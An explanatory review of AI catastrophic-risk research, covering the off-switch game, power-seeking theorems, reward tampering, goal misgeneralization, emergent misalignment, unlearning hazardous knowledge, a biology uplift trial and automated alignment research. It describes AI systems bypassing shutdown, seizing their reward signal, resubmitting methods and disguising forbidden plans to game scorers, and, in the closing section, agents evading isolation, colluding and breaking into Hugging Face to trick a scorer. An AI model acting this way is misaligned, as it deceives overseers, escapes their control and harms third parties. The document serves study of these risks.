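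*AI Safety* describes an arrangement in which this happens on purpose. A separate program has the goal and proposes actions, while the predictor estimates their consequences. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the project will run into the same alignment failures as ordinary agents. This objection is strongest when the two programs work together, because an agent that proposes enough plans may find a harmful one that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. It is weaker when scientists use the predictor only to compare theories and suggest experiments, since people then decide what to do with the answers.

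## What have researchers proved about catastrophic risk?

Nobody has proved that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. A theorem only establishes what follows from its assumptions, so no theorem could settle the question alone. Researchers have built small mathematical models of particular dangers, such as a machine that resists shutdown. The calculations are mostly easy to check, but researchers disagree about whether real AI systems would resemble the models.

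### A machine that accepts shutdown

Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that machines should be uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a theorem based on part of that idea. Its four authors, including Russell, were machine learning and robotics researchers at Berkeley, and one of them, Pieter Abbeel, also worked at OpenAI.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot considering an action that is worth *U* to its owner. The owner knows *U*, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the owner either allows the action or presses the switch. Having the robot off is worth 0 to the owner. The model assumes that the robot wants whatever is best for the owner and that the owner is rational, meaning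 the owner allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0.

Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], because the owner blocks every harmful action. The theorem is that waiting is never the worse choice:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The proof is that the larger of *U* and 0 is always at least *U* and at least 0, so its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* might be positive and might be negative.

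Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If the robot waits, the owner allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8.

Real owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*. This is more than the 4 that acting without permission is worth only if *e* is below one third. If the owner is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 2, so the robot does better by acting without permission.

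The robot's confidence also affects whether it defers. If it assigned the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9 − 10.1*e*. It would then defer only to an owner who made the wrong choice less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain of its goal has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes.

A machine is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But a machine could use the same reasoning to override adults if it underestimated their judgment. Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be much less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

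The original paper assumed that the robot's beliefs followed a bell curve and that the owner's mistakes followed a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. The robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

This more general solution still takes the robot's beliefs as given. Ryan Carey's 2018 paper "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" argues that programmers may get those beliefs wrong, and that the robot can then lose its incentive to accept shutdown. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance games that Russell favours.) Suppose a programming error makes the robot in the example believe that the bad outcome is worth +2, when it is really worth −20. The robot now thinks that acting is worth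 8.4 and that waiting can't be worth more. If it also believes that its owner sometimes makes mistakes, it will bypass the switch and treat any attempt to press it as one of those mistakes.

The owner may also know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) changes the model so that each side sees only part of the situation. In an invented example, half of all software updates are routine and worth 5, and the other half are risky, worth +10 on new computers and −20 on old ones. The robot knows which kind of update it has, while the owner knows only whether the computers are new or old, which are equally likely. If the robot always waits for approval, an owner with old computers has to refuse everything, since the average of 5 and −20 is negative. Averaged over new and old computers, always waiting is worth 3.75. If the robot installs routine updates without asking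 and waits only with risky ones, the average rises to 5. The robot therefore serves the owner best by sometimes bypassing the off switch, even though both are rational and the robot has no selfish goal.

These results describe when a well-intentioned machine would accept correction, so they provide little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. They assume that the machine already aims to do what is good for its owner, which is the hardest part. The original game also has only one decision, and the off switch is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

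### Do most goals favour power?

Instrumental convergence, the claim that machines with very different goals would all find power useful, began as an informal argument. Turner, Smith and colleagues formalized it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Alexander Turner was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. His co-authors were at Oregon State, Mississippi State and Berkeley, and included Rohin Shah, who later led the work on Google DeepMind's plan for addressing severe harm.

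They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward in each. A goal in this model is a list of the rewards for every state. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the total reward that the agent can expect from state *s* if it always makes the best choice. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't change it. The discount rate *γ* is between 0 and 1, and is higher for an agent that gives more weight to later rewards. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step, and E takes the average over possible goals.

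Suppose a robot can go left, to a single final state where it must stay forever, or right, to a hallway that leads to three final states. The final states have rewards that are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The average of one such number is 1/2, and the average of the highest of three is 3/4, so the left side has a power of 1/2 and the hallway has a power of 3/4. A robot that cares only about where it ends up should go wherever the highest of the four rewards is, which is on the right with probability 3/4.

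The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The 10 is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues mean this kind of count when they write that "most" goals favour one choice. Their proof shows that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, so whenever a goal favours the smaller set, swapping some rewards produces a goal that favours the larger.

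If shutdown is a single final state and staying on can lead to thousands of others, most goals favour staying on. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though few resemble the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents like those in their theorem would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

An argument for catastrophic risk needs several steps beyond this theorem. The theorem covers perfect decision-makers in finite worlds that they can see completely. It counts all rearrangements of the rewards equally, although, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers try to choose good goals. They conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

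Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed the requirement of perfect decisions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their result covers any way of making decisions that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes. This includes a robot that always picks the worst outcome, since the lowest of the four rewards is also on the right three times out of four. The result therefore shows that "tending to seek power" can come from the number of options available, without any ambition.

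Philosophers have questioned how much this kind of counting can support. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defenses establishes it. A weak version can fall far short of a strong one. In the example of the four final states, the robot's preference for three rooms over one gives it no particular reason to take over the building.

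In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also supposes that a machine's desires are random. He finds that a rational machine would then be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires and give it more choices later. But he thinks these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. Gallow wrote an early draft as a fellow of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

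A third philosopher, Tarsney (2025), is more sympathetic. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may not help much in predicting what agents will do, because their options cannot always be ranked by power. For example, it is hard to say whether a billion dollars gives someone more power than a seat in the Senate. This matters less for a machine that could gain almost complete control, since that option would rank above nearly all others.

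Turner himself has had reservations. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post about an early version of the work, he called one of his links "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to trained systems only "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. He argued in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", that training with rewards does not generally produce a system whose goal is reward. If he is right, the mathematics still holds, but we can infer much less from it about the systems that companies build.

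### When an objective leaves something out

Designers leave things out of the goals they choose for machines. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a machine pursues an incomplete goal. Both were at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and NeurIPS published the paper in its 2020 proceedings.

In their model, people care about *L* features of the world, and more of each is always better. The machine's objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the machine can increase one feature only by reducing another. Its objective does not penalize reducing the omitted features, and if the machine settles into a final state, all of them will be at their lowest possible values.

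One of their examples is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four numbers, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the features start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement. As the system moves resources towards these two, the total first rises to 20, when each feature is at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and the other two are at 0. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

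This loss is limited. The main theorem describes when it can be as large as you like. Write *s* for a state of the world, *U*(*s*) for its utility to people, and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 for the limit on resources. The condition is that, for every number *u*, the set of states with

*C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*

is compact. This roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete objective and any level of harm, the machine will eventually do more harm than that, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, some incomplete objectives escape this guarantee.

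In an invented example with two features, the machine's objective is to increase *x*, but people also care about *y*. The resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 0. True utility is −2^(−*x*) − 2^(−*y*), so more of either feature helps, but each extra unit helps less than the last.

| *x*, in the objective | *y*, left out | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.1 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |
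| 20 | −20 | −1,048,576 |

The machine's score improves in every row, and at first people benefit as well. Later, each gain in *x* adds almost nothing to utility, while each loss in *y* reduces it by more than the one before. If *y* could not fall below −3, utility would never fall below −8.1. If utility were *x* + *y*, each loss would cancel the matching gain, and the machine could continue forever without net harm.

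In practice, harm usually has some limit, if only because the number of people who can die is finite. The theorem also assumes that the machine never stops optimising and that nobody corrects it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that correction can solve the problem. Each step makes things better if people keep updating the objective to cover the features that currently matter most, the machine wastes no resources, and it doesn't change the world faster than people can react. But the machine must not interfere with the updates, which raises the off-switch problem again.

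The theorem sets no minimum size of harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply it to clickbait and misinformation as well as to more capable future systems. It therefore supports research under the broad definition of AI safety at least as directly as research under the catastrophe-focused one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a more recent preprint by Marklund, Infanger and the Stanford reinforcement learning researcher Benjamin Van Roy, is explicitly about catastrophe. It examines how much information a designer would have to supply to make an objective safe. A consequentialist objective rewards outcomes, whatever the machine does to bring them about.

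Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold *V* set between two baselines. In the first, a robot acts with no knowledge of the world or of what people want. It probably falls over, which is useless but harmless. In the second, an extremely capable robot pursues a randomly chosen goal and may rearrange the whole world to achieve it. This standard is relative and does not require mass deaths.

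The theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ *D* / *p*, where *D* = *V* log₂(*V*/*v*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *v*))

Here *v* is the average result of competently pursuing a random goal, plus half the standard deviation of that result. *D* is larger when safe outcomes are rare. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The number *p* is the highest of these averages. If *p* is small, the designer has to describe many safe outcomes because most of them will be unattainable.

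With *V* = 0.5, *v* = 0.001 and *p* equal to one in a million, *D* is about 4 and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real minimum to be far larger. For a coding agent, they suggest that one safe outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem proves that a minimum exists, but whether a designer could supply that much information depends on these estimates.

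It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a machine that learns one blackout would be terrible learns nothing about a nearly identical blackout. People and AI systems generalise much better than that. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would probably still be too demanding to meet, and leave a fuller treatment to later work.

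Limiting the machine's capabilities helps. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a small amount of information can produce an objective that does some good if the machine doesn't optimise it too hard. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Keeping an agent's behaviour close to that of an original model may become a weaker safeguard as systems improve. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen et al. (2025) studied the case where the original model predicts what a trusted person would do. A careful predictor has to allow for unusual behaviour, so an advanced agent may be able to do something the person never would while staying close to the model's predictions. Cohen et al. proved a version of this result. They also trained a language model with rewards and found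 evidence that the problem could matter in practice, though current systems are too weak to fail in exactly the way the theory describes.

### Machines that take over their own reward

Michael Cohen had already considered what an advanced agent might do with its reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) has the most alarming conclusion of the four main results. Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote it with Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI model assumes that an agent maximises reward, and Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning.

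In their example, a box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. As far as the agent knows, its reward might be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two have always matched, so the agent can't tell from its past observations which is right. It could find out by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

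The agent risks little reward by running the test. Suppose it gives the camera explanation only a 10% probability and usually receives a reward of 0.6. If the trick works, it could gain an extra 0.4 at each of the next million steps. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 40,000, while the agent would lose at most 1 from one failed test.

The agent would then have an incentive to make sure nobody ever moved the paper. It could always make its reward a little safer with better defenses and more energy, which people need to grow food. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

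That conclusion depends on six assumptions, which in plain terms are:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for what it observes.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. Testing the explanations costs little, whichever one is true.
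5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The third assumption is among the most contested. Nobody fully understands which explanations neural networks tend to learn, so training might favour the intended one. The fifth depends heavily on what the agent can do. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that it fails for an agent with restricted actions, but that internet access could give an agent many complex actions. The sixth is fairly convincing if the agent is much more capable than the many people and machines trying to stop it, but less so if it is only slightly better.

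Critics also dispute a premise behind the whole list, that the agent plans to maximise reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discusses whether trained models pursue reward. A person can know that heroin would feel wonderful and still refuse it, because they care about other things and want to go on caring about them. Turner similarly objects that reward shapes a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal.

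Cohen and colleagues qualify their claim in the summary with "Given a few assumptions, we argue", and several of those assumptions are claims about what is likely. Their paper is therefore an argument supported by a formal model. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated how likely each assumption was. Even someone who gave each of the six a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would be only 53% confident that all six were true.

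### An argument about today's methods

All four results concern idealised agents and reveal little about what training a neural network produces. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann address that question in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which appeared at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, in 2024. Ngo, a former DeepMind research engineer, was then at OpenAI, while Chan was at Berkeley and Mindermann at Oxford. The paper argues, without proving a theorem, that artificial general intelligence could become dangerous in three steps if developers train it roughly as they train today's most capable models.

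In the first step, developers reward a system according to people's judgments, which are sometimes wrong. A system that understands how people train and check it can learn to exploit their mistakes, and to behave well only where they would notice. In the second step, the system develops goals that still guide its behaviour in unfamiliar situations and may differ from what its developers wanted. Goal misgeneralization could happen this way in a very capable system. In the third step, the system finds that gaining power would help it achieve those goals. During training, the best way to gain power may be to appear trustworthy until people deploy it.

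The third step relies on instrumental convergence, so the objections of Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney apply to it too. The objection that designers don't choose goals at random is weaker here, because this step concerns goals that nobody chose. The argument doesn't prove its conclusion from precise assumptions, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann claim only that what it describes could happen without substantial effort to prevent it. Its advantage over the theorems is that its first two steps describe what training does to real systems, so researchers can look for both in existing models.

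## What have experiments on advanced AI systems found?

In experiments, trained AI systems have pursued goals that nobody gave them, cheated on tasks that researchers scored, and misbehaved in areas unrelated to their training. These are roughly the faults that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expected from today's methods. Other researchers have measured whether AI models help beginners with dangerous biology and whether more training can correct known faults. No catastrophe occurred in any of this work, so using it as evidence of catastrophic risk requires a further argument about what the same faults would do in more powerful systems.

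### The wrong goal in a simple game

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and four colleagues reported what they call the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The team included David Krueger and other machine learning researchers from Cambridge, Tübingen, Edinburgh and DeepMind. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, published the paper in 2022.

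Langosco and colleagues rewarded the system only for reaching the coin. During training they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to get there reliably. When they then moved the coin to random places, the character still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The system had kept its skills and was using them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers think this could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a system that can't do anything useful can only cause accidents.

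They also checked how much the character was ignoring the coin. A character that ignored it completely would still bump into it sometimes, so they worked out how often it would have missed an invisible coin. The trained system missed the real coin less often than this, so the coin still had some influence on it.

It was also unclear whether the system had learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall, it kept going all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chose the character's moves.

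Similar things happened in other games. The researchers trained a simulated mouse to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the reward in training had not distinguished between colour and shape. In a game that rewarded opening chests, a system trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use.

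To separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path that a system takes, which they write as *τ*. One explanation is that the system is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is following fixed habits. A system shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new conditions and, on average,

*p*(*τ* | pursuing a goal) > *p*(*τ* | following habits)

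One experiment used a small grid to test a way of calculating the probability that a system is pursuing a goal. The probability was over 99.9% for a simulated system that kept going to the place where its target used to be, and about 7% for one that had memorised a single route and got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in complex environments, so it would be hard to apply to a chatbot.

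Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the original result and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to teach a system to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a training method that avoids the failure without any new information about rewards, although it lets the system practise in the changed levels. Each of these remedies requires someone to know or guess what will change after training. That is easy in CoinRun but much harder with a general-purpose system that millions of people use in ways its designers never considered.

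Langosco and colleagues connect their work to catastrophe in their introduction, where they argue that a highly advanced system with the wrong goal might seek power, deceive its operators and stop them from shutting it down. They cite the power-seeking theorems in support, but the agents they tested in games did none of these things.

### Misbehaviour that spreads

In CoinRun, a system learned one wrong goal from ambiguous training, but large language models can go wrong more broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained existing models on answers containing computer code with security flaws, in a study later published in *Nature*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, recounts that the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

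In the same study, models trained on secure code did not develop the wider problem. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the researchers presented as educational, so the security flaws alone can't explain it. The models may have picked up on what the original answers implied about the assistant, which was giving insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it.

The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so other models may not react in the same way. Giving a disturbing answer in a chat is also very different from carrying out a harmful plan over weeks.

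In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar spread, in which a model that had learned to cheat its way to a high score, known as reward hacking, went on to misbehave more broadly. This is more relevant to how companies work than the insecure-code result, because a developer has no reason to fill its training data with sabotaged programs but can easily reward cheating by accident if its automatic tests have gaps.

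Both results are evidence that a small fault in training can have more than a small, local effect. They don't show how far such a fault would spread in a much more capable system, or whether the developer would notice it before release. The models in both studies misbehaved openly enough for researchers to measure the misbehavior.

### From exam questions to the laboratory bench

To study misuse, researchers have to measure how much a model could help somebody cause harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) was an early public attempt, a multiple-choice exam that tests knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The large team came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and several universities, and Dan Hendrycks was one of its two senior members. The version in the ICML proceedings has 3,668 questions, while a version with a newer introduction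 has 4,157 and lists the cost of writing them as over $200,000.

Because publishing questions about how to build weapons would be dangerous, Li and colleagues used questions about knowledge that precedes, closely resembles or is a component of the hazardous knowledge. They removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test. Models got about the same proportion right on the private questions as on the public ones, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the more sensitive ones.

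They also developed a way to make a model forget. They measured how its internal activity differed when they told it that it was a novice in a subject and when they told it that it was an expert. They then trained it to reduce the sum of two penalties:

total penalty = forget penalty + *α* × retain penalty

The forget penalty is high when the model's activity on hazardous text is far from that of a novice. The retain penalty is high when this training has changed the model's activity on ordinary text. The number *α* sets how much weight keeping ordinary knowledge gets. The table below shows the percentage of questions that two models answered correctly before and after this training. Guessing would get about 25%.

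| Test | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, after | Yi-34B, before | Yi-34B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| General knowledge | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

The models lost nearly all of the hazardous knowledge that the exam could detect and kept most of their general knowledge, but they also lost a good deal of harmless introductory virology and computer security. To test whether an attacker could recover the lost knowledge, the researchers used a program that searches for wording to get past a model's defenses. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the altered model after 2,500. They tested only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, so the result is weak evidence that the knowledge was permanently removed.

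Li and colleagues point out that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer the questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much. But a high score doesn't show that the model can combine the facts into a working sequence of steps, or that the person using it has the practical skill to carry those steps out, which no written exam can measure.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested that skill in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Most of them worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience took part in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters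 that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

Participants received safety training but weren't taught the techniques or told which materials to choose. The tasks modelled the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant could grow human cells, assemble the right DNA and produce the virus.

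Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the numbers equal, so the trial is not evidence that AI made people worse at the work.

The trial also gives little assurance that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, so the trial could easily miss a real effect. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, the internet group's 6.6% would rise to about 12%. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

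The results for individual steps were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit). They chose this analysis after finding that few people had finished.

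One reason for failure was that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and a beginner may not know enough to spot the mistake. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what sterile technique or a healthy cell looks like. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them.

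These results do not establish what the models of 2026 can do. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes with DNA sequences could remove one of the main obstacles, and specialised biology tools or greater experience with AI might remove others. Anthropic later judged that one of its models can help with known weapons, but it based that judgment on its own assessment rather than a repeat of this trial.

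The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. It supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants could attempt the tasks separately instead of joining them into one process. But a real attacker might have more time than the trial's eight weeks, or some scientific training. The results could therefore overstate or understate the risk of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people would want to cause one.

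### AI systems that correct other AI systems

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to fix ten faults in AI systems, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking, social bias and leaking private information. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Wen was at Berkeley and Kirchner worked at Anthropic.

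For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model and wrote up its method before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the retrained model. The agents could read one another's results, but they couldn't see the test questions or train the small model to copy a stronger one.

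The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, the method has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combine several tests by taking the geometric mean of these shares, which means multiplying them together and taking the appropriate root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing one version of a problem and ignoring the rest.

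The agents found methods that improved the models on all ten faults. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never optimised for. Most of the gains also appeared in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

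For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well partly through luck. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

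The researchers also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and one described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents built training data to imitate the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the cheating produced a method that the paper reports as a success. But Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents, checked their code and reviewed the suspected cheating, so a trick that this model doesn't recognise could have got past every check. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

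In another test, closer to what a company would do, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, and raised that model's alignment score on Petri to 65%. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%. Sonnet's best method used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score directly, so the result is weaker evidence of a general improvement than the tests on unseen questions. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

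The study shows that agents can reduce faults that people have already identified and can measure. It doesn't show that the improvements would last through extensive further training, or that the approach works on faults that appear only when a system acts alone for days. Those faults are closer to what worries people about loss of control, and each experiment on them would take much longer than half an hour.

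### A real intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which was not set up as an experiment in misbehaviour. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software by using a particular flaw, but some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of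 the agents joined the attack.

METR concluded that in the Hugging Face incident, the agents broke in mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. They had quickly found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check their methods. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier repeated OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

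This is reward hacking, which researchers had already seen many times in the laboratory, but the scale and the teamwork are new. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one agent assigned work to many of the rest. Researchers usually test one model at a time in the laboratory, so they could miss behaviour that appears only when hundreds of copies can communicate. The agents also found the message channel and the outside target themselves, so a common complaint about laboratory tests, that researchers write the scenario to produce the result, doesn't apply here. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

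The investigation has important limits. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR analysed only those that used the message board, so the figures don't measure how likely any one agent was to misbehave. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

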